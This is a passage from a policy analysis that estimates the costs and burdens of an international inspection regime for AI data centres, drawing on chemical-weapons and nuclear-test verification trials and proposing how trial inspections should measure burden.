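At the lowest IAEA rate, €11,500 (about $12,500), the cost is $150 million a year. Without the correction for travel, it would be $90 million. Visiting two nearby sites on one trip would save some travel days and reduce the cost to about $120 million.

This would be a large inspectorate. Its 12,000 field days are 84% of what the IAEA uses worldwide. At 50 field days per inspector, it would need 240 inspectors, while the OPCW has about 100, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

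The inspectorate's spending is less than a quarter of the total in the table below. Apart from the IAEA rate and the figures for location checks, most of the inputs are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, analysts and headquarters | 12,000 field days at $12,500 | $150 million |
| Equipment at the sites | $2 million per facility | $200 million |
| Servers for location checks | Near the middle of the published range | $8 million |
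| Governments' treaty offices and escorts | Assumed | $20 million |
| Companies' preparation and escorts | 400 visits at $500,000 | $200 million |
| Lost computing | 0.1% of capacity, at $9.52 per accelerator-hour | $83 million |
| Total | | About $660 million |

The equipment figure assumes that each site needs $8 million of hardware that lasts five years, plus $400,000 a year for upkeep and electricity. Most of the $8 million buys the three trusted racks, and the rest pays for taps, cameras and locked enclosures. The $500,000 per visit is near the bottom of the Defense Department's range at today's prices.

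An inspection in this example costs about $58,000, $375,000 or $1.65 million, depending on the definition. The lowest figure is the marginal cost of 30 field days at the IAEA's rates for travel and pay. The middle figure is the inspectorate's $150 million divided by 400 visits, and the highest is the total cost of the regime divided by the same number. The total comes to $6.6 million per facility, of which the inspectorate spends $1.5 million. That $1.5 million is much more than the IAEA's average per facility because each site receives 120 field days a year, compared with about ten at a nuclear facility.

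### What changes the total

| Change to the example | Yearly total |
|---|---|
| No change | $660 million |
| One visit a year to each site | $400 million |
| Twelve visits a year to each site | $1.36 billion |
| Field days at the IAEA's highest rate, with voluntary money and administration | $760 million |
| Inspectors earn $500,000 a year | $750 million |
| Visits cost companies $40,000, as at ordinary chemical plants | $480 million |
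| Chip counts only, with no trusted racks and no lost computing | $420 million |
| Verification takes 1% of computing capacity | $1.41 billion |

Lost computing is the most important uncertainty. Raising the loss from 0.1% to 1% adds $750 million, five times the inspectorate's whole budget. Negotiators would therefore save far more by avoiding software that slows every machine by 1% than by cutting a few million dollars from spending on inspectors.

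The number of visits also affects the cost greatly, mostly because companies have to prepare for them. Going from four visits a year to twelve adds $300 million for the inspectorate and $400 million for the companies. The estimate for companies may be too high, since they would get better with practice and wouldn't have to prepare from scratch every month.

Salaries could be a serious problem for recruitment without greatly affecting the total cost. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare inspectors' pay with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn. Paying all 240 inspectors $500,000 instead of $130,000 would add $89 million. Most inspectors wouldn't need such rare skills, because a good technician can check serial numbers. Paying only 60 of them the higher salary would add about $22 million. Retaining inspectors might be harder than funding their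 salaries. The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise.

The example leaves out several costs that would be hard to avoid. The inspectorate would need money to set up before its first visit, and intelligence agencies would have to search for secret sites. Companies might also lose customers who didn't want inspectors near their data. Using the IAEA rate also means assuming the same balance between field work and office work as in nuclear safeguards. If AI inspectors needed twice as much analysis for each day in the field, the $150 million figure would be much too low.

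### Compared with investment in data centres

A million accelerators at $30,000 each cost $30 billion. The example's $660 million a year is about 2% of that, or 11% over five years. This is a noticeable expense for the owners, but it is only about 0.8% of the value of the computing, which is about $83 billion a year at the rental price in the table. The largest American technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other long-term investments, and the example's annual cost is well under 1% of that.

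Inspection costs less relative to the price of the chips when sites are larger. If each of the 100 facilities had 100,000 accelerators, the visits and equipment might cost about the same, while a loss of 0.1% of computing would cost ten times as much. The total would rise to $1.41 billion a year, or about 0.5% of the $300 billion the chips would have cost.

The cost per accelerator is higher at smaller sites. At sites with 5,000 accelerators, the size that worries Scher and Thiergart, the inspections in the example would cost about $1,240 per accelerator a year, nearly twice as much as at sites with 10,000. A regime that had to include such sites would need cheaper methods for them, such as smaller teams, location checks and occasional video tours.

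An inspection regime may go unfunded even if it costs little compared with investment in AI. The IAEA's safeguards cost very little compared with the world's nuclear industry, but the agency's members still froze its budget.

### Member states pay

In a multilateral agreement, the simplest approach is for governments to split the cost on an agreed scale. The OPCW expects €80.0 million of its 2026 budget to come from such contributions. Under this arrangement, companies have no influence over who inspects them or how much the inspectorate can spend.

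The inspectorate depends on its members paying, however. When the OPCW's members approved its 2026 budget, 32 of them were in arrears. The OPCW lists unpaid contributions as a significant risk, and it aims to keep €8 million to €9 million in reserve, enough to cover little more than a month of spending. The IAEA collected 97% of its contributions for 2024, but members still owed it €48.8 million from that year and earlier ones.

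Arrears would be more dangerous in an agreement led by two countries. If the United States and China each paid half, either could stop inspections in both countries by withholding its share. They could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance into a fund that neither could withdraw from alone. Voluntary donations are a worse remedy, because donors can choose which work to support, and a host could object that its rivals were paying for extra inspections of its sites.

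Governments can also charge the inspected state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states with chemical weapons or weapons factories reimburse the OPCW for verifying their destruction, while all members share the cost of industry inspections. The OPCW expects only about €248,000 from these reimbursements in 2026, and some states are behind on those payments too. The IAEA expects to recover about €1.5 million under its safeguards agreements, less than 1% of its regular verification budget. Charging the inspected state seems fair when its activities create the need for inspections, but it gives that state a reason to demand fewer of them.

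### Rivals inspect each other

In reciprocal inspection, each country pays for its own inspectors and for escorting the other side's. Neither can cut the other's inspection budget, which is an advantage between rivals. But the inspectors are not independent of their own government, so the host can dismiss an unwelcome finding as political.

Two groups used a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to study how common this arrangement is. The database covers 99 verification mechanisms dating from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Watches?* that the two countries inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements.

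| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The countries themselves | 95% | 53% |
| A body created by the treaty, or an existing outside body | 5% | 47% |

Chennery and colleagues also found that international bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, though they made up only 21% of all the mechanisms. They take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when one side suspects the other. That is plausible, but there are only 13 cases, and most of the international bodies belong to multilateral agreements, so the pattern could instead come from the number of countries involved.

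Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral agreements in which governments inspect AI companies, and build an international inspectorate later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead want a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, because a neutral body saves many countries from organising inspections of one another and produces findings that are harder to dismiss. Both groups did their work at a two-day event in April 2026, so their proposals are early ideas, and neither includes a budget.

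They disagree partly about how many countries would join. If only the United States and China did, reciprocal inspection would have by far the stronger precedent and need no new organisation. If 30 countries had data centres worth checking and each inspected all the others, there would be 870 inspection relationships, and a single inspectorate would be much cheaper.

International bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They propose that an AI regime rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power use, chip sales and cloud computing, with visits when something looks wrong. This would reduce spending on travel but increase the need for capital and analysts, the costs an inspectorate with a frozen budget would find hardest to meet.

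### Companies pay

Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposals for export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security could accredit private auditors to do much of the checking, but no such system exists yet. Companies already bear some of the cost, because data centres that want a special authorisation to receive American chips have to keep inventory logs and report to the bureau twice a year.

Chip makers could pay for location checks. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. NVIDIA has said it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in the chip's communication with servers that NVIDIA runs.

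That may be good enough for American export controls but would be hard to use in a treaty with China. Avellar and Grunewald point out that anyone who controls the servers can falsify the measurements. China would have little reason to trust an American company with the servers. A treaty would need servers that both sides could check, or two separate networks, which would roughly double the cost. Even then, it would be among the cheapest items in the example.

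A private auditor is less independent if the company it audits chooses and pays it, because the auditor then has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the contract. The inspecting party could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, with each company contributing according to how many accelerators it has. Companies would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't reward a lenient auditor.

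The same kind of fee could support an international inspectorate. In the example, an annual fee of $150 per accelerator, or 0.5% of the chip's purchase price, would cover all the inspectors, analysts and headquarters. Revenue would grow with the number of accelerators, so the inspectorate wouldn't need to ask its members for a larger budget every time companies built more data centres. The main weakness is that a company hiding accelerators would also avoid the fee on them, and its government would have to collect the money from everyone else.

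## How a trial inspection should measure burden

The example with 100 facilities depends on several assumptions, such as $500,000 of company effort per visit and a loss of 0.1% of computing capacity. Trial inspections could replace many of these assumptions with measurements. In a trial, a team follows draft inspection rules at a working site before any treaty is in force, and both sides record what they do and how long it takes.

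### Trials at chemical plants

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention also began with guesses. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) examined the staff and resources an inspectorate would need, and found that the resources were the hardest part to quantify without trials at existing facilities. *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991), a study for the US arms control agency, cites recent estimates for the same Schedule 2 plant that ranged from three inspectors for three days to ten inspectors for five days, or 9 to 50 inspector-days. Analysts also put the number of such plants worldwide between 70 and 200. If each plant were inspected once a year, the total could be anywhere from 630 to 10,000 inspector-days.

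Ross and colleagues thought that only detailed procedures could narrow the range for a single plant. Lewis (1989) reports in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* that by March 1989 the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had all tested such procedures in mock inspections of their own chemical plants. Two years later, Ross and colleagues could draw on more than 40 trials at military and civilian sites.

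The Conference on Disarmament (1989), the forum in Geneva where countries negotiated the convention, published detailed reports on a West German trial and a French one.

| | West Germany, February 1989 | France, March 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 5 | 3 |
| Length of the inspection | 1 day | 2 days |
| Inspector-days | 5 | 6 |
| Preparation | Initial visit 16 days earlier | Initial visit and several meetings; 7 days for the whole exercise |
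| Effect on the plant | Not measured | No lost production, but about three months of a manager's time |
| Result | Records and samples matched the declaration | Inspectors found a small diversion that the plant had staged |

The German plant made about 30 other products on the same equipment and produced the declared chemical for only a few weeks a year. The inspectors compared the plant's records of purchases, stocks and sales, and watched technicians analyse samples in three laboratories. The German report attributes the fast pace partly to the team's size and partly to the initial visit. It warns that an international team arriving at short notice, without knowing the plant, would need longer.

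The French figures are more useful for measuring burden because they include the host's time. Three months is about 63 working days, so the plant's supervisors spent roughly ten days on the trial for every inspector-day. An observer who timed only the inspectors would have missed about nine-tenths of the effort.

The French trial also revealed a problem that would be hard to predict without carrying out an inspection. The plant's staff were supposed to take samples for a laboratory to analyse, but the laboratory couldn't fit the work into its schedule. The inspectors settled for air samples, and the results arrived after the inspection had ended.

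The trials were a better guide to team size than the Office of Technology Assessment's later forecast of six to ten inspectors. The French report recommended four, and British plants now receive no more than four. The low totals of five and six inspector-days are less reliable because they leave out the initial visits. The three French inspectors spent two days on their initial visit, which would double their total to 12 inspector-days.

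It is hard to tell how much the trial inspections changed the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes four British trials at military sites. Britain concluded that inspectors could check even a store of nuclear weapons without learning its secrets, if they had access to a random selection of places instead of the whole site. By 1991 the draft rules for challenge inspections included managed access, which is also in the final treaty. The United States used two trials to test another idea, in which inspectors start with the least intrusive checks and go further only if questions remain.

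The French report also recommended 48 hours' notice, the minimum that Schedule 2 sites now get, and described a specific agreement for each plant as vital. But the draft treaty already contained a model for such agreements, and the chemical industry strongly supported them. The trials probably did more to show that these provisions were workable than to create them.

### What the Joint Verification Experiment required

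Ross and colleagues point out that every national trial used only citizens of the country holding it, so nobody needed interpreters or had to ship equipment abroad. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was a tougher test of language and shipping demands because the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September.

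The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but had not ratified it because they disagreed about how to check the size. The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

US Air Force transport planes were taking on cargo for Semipalatinsk by April, five months before the explosion there, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. In July, crews loaded 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment. The American team also used its own drilling rig at the Soviet site so that the hole would meet the team's specifications. Counting effort only from the day of the explosion would have missed most of this work.

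A trial report should separate the cost of staging the trial from the cost of the inspection. The Nevada test cost $25 million, compared with $10 million to $60 million for each of the 15 to 20 other tests held there every year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The test's only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring, so the whole $25 million was a cost of the experiment. In routine use, inspectors would measure explosions that the host had planned anyway, and only the extra drilling, equipment and staff would count as verification costs.

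On the day of the second explosion, the US government said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). It had favoured CORRTEX from the start, so its verdict was hardly independent. Stronger evidence is that the two countries then agreed on the verification rules and brought the treaty into force in 1990. The same centre's *Lab-to-Lab* credits the experiment with making this possible.

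### The Lucid and Amodo installations

Amodo mentions the Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration for work on AI. No two rival countries have yet held a similar trial in a data centre, but two engineering companies are building test installations.

The startup Lucid Computing has installed a testbed for AI verification at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first version, in which two servers with eight H100 accelerators each continue to run the institute's ordinary work. The system is meant to verify where the servers are, which jobs they run and which model they have loaded. A security board starts before the rest of the server, checks the server's components and signs the power readings. Other devices restrict and record network traffic, and a separate machine compares all these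 signals with the jobs the host has declared.

The institute also controls the red team, which tries to defeat the system. Its attacks include replacing the software stored in components, faking identity reports, falsifying power readings and hiding messages in network traffic. Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance, and the two sides agreed beforehand to publish failures as well as successes. This is better than letting the builder test its own product. The project is due to last 18 months.

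Lucid has set four targets:

- Estimate the amount of computing from power readings with an error of at most 10%.
- Detect any unauthorised move of the accelerators.
- Detect network traffic above an approved limit.
- Fix every serious security flaw that the tests find.

None of the targets concerns burden. Lucid aims to learn which combinations of methods survive attack "and at what cost", but it sets no limits on job slowdown, downtime during installation, the operator's staff time or the time to result. It could measure overhead fairly easily by running the same jobs with and without the devices.

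An error within the 10% target could also hide more computation at a larger site. A site with 10,000 accelerators can perform about 12 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. If the estimate is always 10% too low, the site could hide 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than a training run of 10²⁵. If the errors are random and independent for each of the site's 1,250 servers, they mostly cancel out, and the error for the whole site falls to about 0.3%. Two servers are too few to show which case applies, so Lucid's results would be more useful if they listed the error for each server and each type of job.

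Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Network taps record the traffic, and the DiFR method compares the model's outputs with those of a trusted copy, allowing for small rounding differences. Amodo's description of the pilot gives no figures for overhead, staff time or time to result. Amodo did measure time in its memory-wipe experiments, which are a separate project.

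Lucid reports that an Amodo progress review rates several parts of recomputation as "not on track": securing the machines that repeat the work, confirming that taps are installed correctly, and physical security and audits. Attacks on recomputation had not started. These tasks would take much of the inspectors' and host's time, so measuring only the software would leave out a good deal of the burden.

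### A recording sheet

Results from different trials are comparable only if everyone counts the same things. The sheet below sets out a possible standard. The baseline is what would have happened without the inspection, and the cost boundary determines which effort to count.

| Measure | Unit | Who logs it | Baseline | Cost boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on site | Inspector-days | Inspecting party, checked against the door log | Zero | Every day with access, however short |
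| Time in the field | Calendar-days | Inspecting party | Zero | Includes travel and rest; headquarters costs stated separately |
| Host's staff time | Staff-days | Host, from timesheets | Time the same staff spend on ordinary audits | Preparation, escorts, lawyers and follow-up |
| Cluster downtime | Accelerator-hours | Automatic job records, copied to both sides | Similar days without an inspection | From the first stopped job to full speed |
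| Verification overhead | Percentage of capacity | Both sides, using agreed test jobs | The same jobs without the devices | Slower jobs, plus machines set aside for checking |
| Interference | Postponed jobs, repairs and deliveries | Host | A normal week | Only delays that the inspection caused |
| Intrusiveness | Rooms, hours of access and records seen | Independent observer | What commercial auditors already see | Everything inspectors saw, including by accident |
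| Time to result | Days | Independent observer | Zero | From the decision to inspect to a finding, including time to explain false alarms |
| Detection power | Chance of finding a stated violation; false alarms | Red team | Inspections with nothing planted | Only violations the inspectors didn't know about |

In a hypothetical example of the sheet, two inspectors spend two days at a site with 10,000 accelerators and test a random sample of 299 chips, enough for a 95% chance of finding a violation that involves 1% of the chips. Each sampled chip is in a different eight-accelerator server, which restarts for the cryptographic identity test. Before the visit, a red team replaces 100 chips with replicas.

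| Measure | Recorded | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time on site | 4 inspector-days | Included in the next row |
| Time in the field | 8 days, including travel | $100,000 at the IAEA's lowest full rate, or $15,000 for pay and travel alone |
| Host's staff time | 40 staff-days: 30 preparing, 8 escorting and 2 on follow-up | $40,000 at an assumed $1,000 a day |
| Cluster downtime | 2,200 accelerator-hours, minus 600 on similar days without an inspection | $15,000 at the B200 price |
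| Verification overhead | None after the visit | – |
| Interference | One delivery and two repairs, each a day late | Not priced |
| Intrusiveness | Three halls for two days; 299 serial numbers and identity reports | Not priced |
| Time to result | 6 days | Not priced |
| Detection power | 3 replicas found; no false alarms | – |

The inspection costs $155,000 in total, or $70,000 if the inspecting party counts only pay and travel. Without the baseline, the downtime would look 38% higher than it was.

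Staging the trial takes up computing time that a real inspection would not. If the 100 replicas stayed in place for five days, the host would lose at least 12,000 accelerator-hours, over seven times the net downtime from the inspection. The host should receive compensation for that loss, but an estimate of a real inspection's burden should exclude it. The estimate should also exclude the observers' time. The French trial had four observers for three inspectors.

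Inspectors who find three replicas in one trial may have been lucky, so the result does not prove that the inspection has a 95% chance of success. Ten successes in ten trials would support a true success rate of at least 74%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of at least 95% would take 59 successes in a row. Nobody is likely to pay for 59 full inspections, but a red team can give inspectors several hundred genuine and fake chips on a bench and record how often they identify them correctly. With that rate, the sampling formula gives the chance of success for a whole visit, provided that the real sample is random.

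### Burden against detection power

The easiest way to reduce the burden of an inspection is to check less, but that also makes the inspection less likely to find a violation. A trial should therefore report each burden figure with the violation the inspection is meant to find, the chance of finding it and the rate of false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because an inspector could catch every fake chip by calling every chip a fake.

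Suppose the replicas are good enough that reading the label exposes only one in ten, while the cryptographic test exposes all of them. Reading a label takes one minute, and the cryptographic test takes five.

| | Labels only | Cryptographic test | Labels only, with a larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips checked | 299 | 299 | 2,994 |
| Inspector-days | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Downtime | None | 1,600 accelerator-hours | None |
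| Chance of finding at least one replica if 1% are fake | 26% | 95% | 95% |
| Inspector-days divided by that chance | 3.9 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Reading 299 labels imposes a quarter of the burden of testing 299 chips cryptographically, but it misses the violation about three times out of four. For a 95% chance of detecting it, inspectors would have to read ten times as many labels, which would take nearly twice as many inspector-days as the cryptographic test.

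One advantage of the larger sample of labels is that no server has to restart. A host whose computing time is very valuable might prefer seven days of label reading to four days of tests. The inspecting party, which pays the inspectors, would probably prefer the tests.

### Whether one score is possible

Combining everything into a single number, such as burden divided by the chance of detection, can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. The small sample of labels scores 3.9, slightly better than the cryptographic test's 4.2, even though it usually fails. Under this score, four inspections that each have a 26% chance of detection count as slightly better than one that is certain to succeed, but together they would have only about a 70% chance of finding the replicas.

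A better method is to fix the required detection power first and then compare costs only among the designs that reach it. An agreement might require a 95% chance of detecting that 1% of the chips are missing, with no more than one false alarm in 100 visits.

A trial can then combine several of the remaining measures by converting them to money. Inspectors' time, the host's staff time and downtime all have prices, even if the parties argue about them. Intrusiveness doesn't have an agreed price. A host might accept $1 million in downtime to keep inspectors away from a new chip layout, while the inspecting party would put no value on keeping it secret. Time to result is also hard to price, because a finding that comes a day after a training run ends may be worth far less than one that comes a day before.

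Negotiators could set limits on intrusiveness and time to result, then compare the total cost of the designs that meet them. They would still have to publish the separate figures, because different parties pay for inspectors and for lost computing.

### Willing hosts and rehearsed visits

Companies that volunteer for trials are probably better organised and less worried about inspection than those that don't. The American trial that Lewis describes lasted three days, at a West Virginia plant whose owner, Akzo, had volunteered. When a Soviet delegation visited American chemical sites a year or two later, one of the two commercial plants it saw was another of Akzo's. Lucid's host has also agreed to let outsiders install equipment on its working servers.

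Cooperation makes inspections faster and may also make violations easier to find. The French report says that the atmosphere of a trial "by no means corresponds to that of a real inspection". The inspectors found the staged diversion fairly easily, but the report warns that they might have missed a systematic diversion backed by a second set of accounts. The trial didn't examine secret production elsewhere on the same site.

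Organisers of AI trials could choose sites by lottery from all the companies the agreement would cover, and compensate the companies chosen. In half of the trials, they could also tell the host's staff to use every delay and restriction the rules allow. Comparing the two halves would show how much the speed of an inspection depended on the host's goodwill. A red team should also write false records to disguise its hidden work, since a violation without them would be easy to detect.

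Advance notice can also make the measured burden too low. In both European trials, the plants knew the date and the inspectors had already toured the buildings. Organisers could follow each announced trial with a second at the same site within the next six months, keeping the date secret until the notice period set by the treaty. If the second trial takes much longer or needs more staff, the first figure was too low. The host should log its readiness work throughout the six months.

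A trial can also understate the burden if the inspectors are the host's own citizens. A foreign team needs visas, interpreters and equipment that the host trusts, and its presence will make the host more guarded. Trials could begin with national teams to test the procedure cheaply, but the burden figures for an international regime should come from exchanges like those between the United States and the Soviet Union.

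### First visits and skilled inspectors

First inspections usually take longer than later ones, so multiplying the cost of a first trial by 400 visits a year would overstate the cost of a regime.

Repeating the trial can show how much of the burden comes from learning and how much is routine. If four visits to one site took 40, 28, 22 and 20 days of the host's staff time, it would be reasonable to plan for 20 staff-days for each later visit. The extra 30 staff-days across the first three visits (20 + 8 + 2) would be the one-off burden of getting started. Some of that extra work would return whenever experienced staff left or the site changed its hardware, so one of the repeats should use new inspectors and new escorts.

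A highly skilled team can make the burden look lower than it would be in routine inspections. The French team consisted of a university professor who also inspected industrial sites, a specialist in making similar chemicals and an industrial engineer. AI trials currently depend on the engineers who designed the equipment. An inspectorate with hundreds of staff couldn't recruit only people like these, so later trials should use ordinary technicians with only the written manual and normal training.

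### From 16 accelerators to 100,000

Lucid acknowledges that 16 accelerators are not a leading developer's cluster and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. It expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices and making sure each is installed correctly.

A small trial can overstate some burdens and understate others. Fixed tasks, such as the safety briefing, make the burden per accelerator look high. But taking one of Lucid's servers offline can idle at most 16 accelerators, while at a large site it could stop a training run that uses thousands. A small trial may also miss rare problems, such as false alarms that occur once in 100,000 checks.

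Testing at two sizes helps, though less than one might hope. Suppose an inspection takes 20 hours of the host's staff time at a site with 16 accelerators and 100 hours at one with 1,024. There are at least two reasonable ways to extend these figures to larger sites. The first assumes a fixed effort plus a constant amount per accelerator:

hours = 18.7 + 0.0794 × N

The second assumes that each doubling in size raises the effort by the same percentage, here about 31%:

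hours = 6.84 × N^0.387

| Estimate of staff hours | 10,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest trial multiplied up in proportion | 12,500 | 125,000 |
| Fixed effort plus an amount per accelerator | 812 | 7,955 |
| Same percentage for each doubling | 242 | 589 |

The second trial rules out the simple proportional estimate, which is at least 15 times too high for the largest site under either formula. Both formulas fit the two trials perfectly, but their predictions for a site with 100,000 accelerators differ by a factor of more than 13. A third trial at a site with 10,000 accelerators would distinguish between them, since one predicts 812 hours and the other 242.

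The third site should also have a similar layout to the large one. If the largest data centres have several buildings, separate security teams and hundreds of customers, a trial in a single hall with 10,000 identical machines could give too low a figure. Organisers could instead run the trial in part of a very large site and separately record the work that involves the whole site, such as freezing deliveries or checking the outside network connections.
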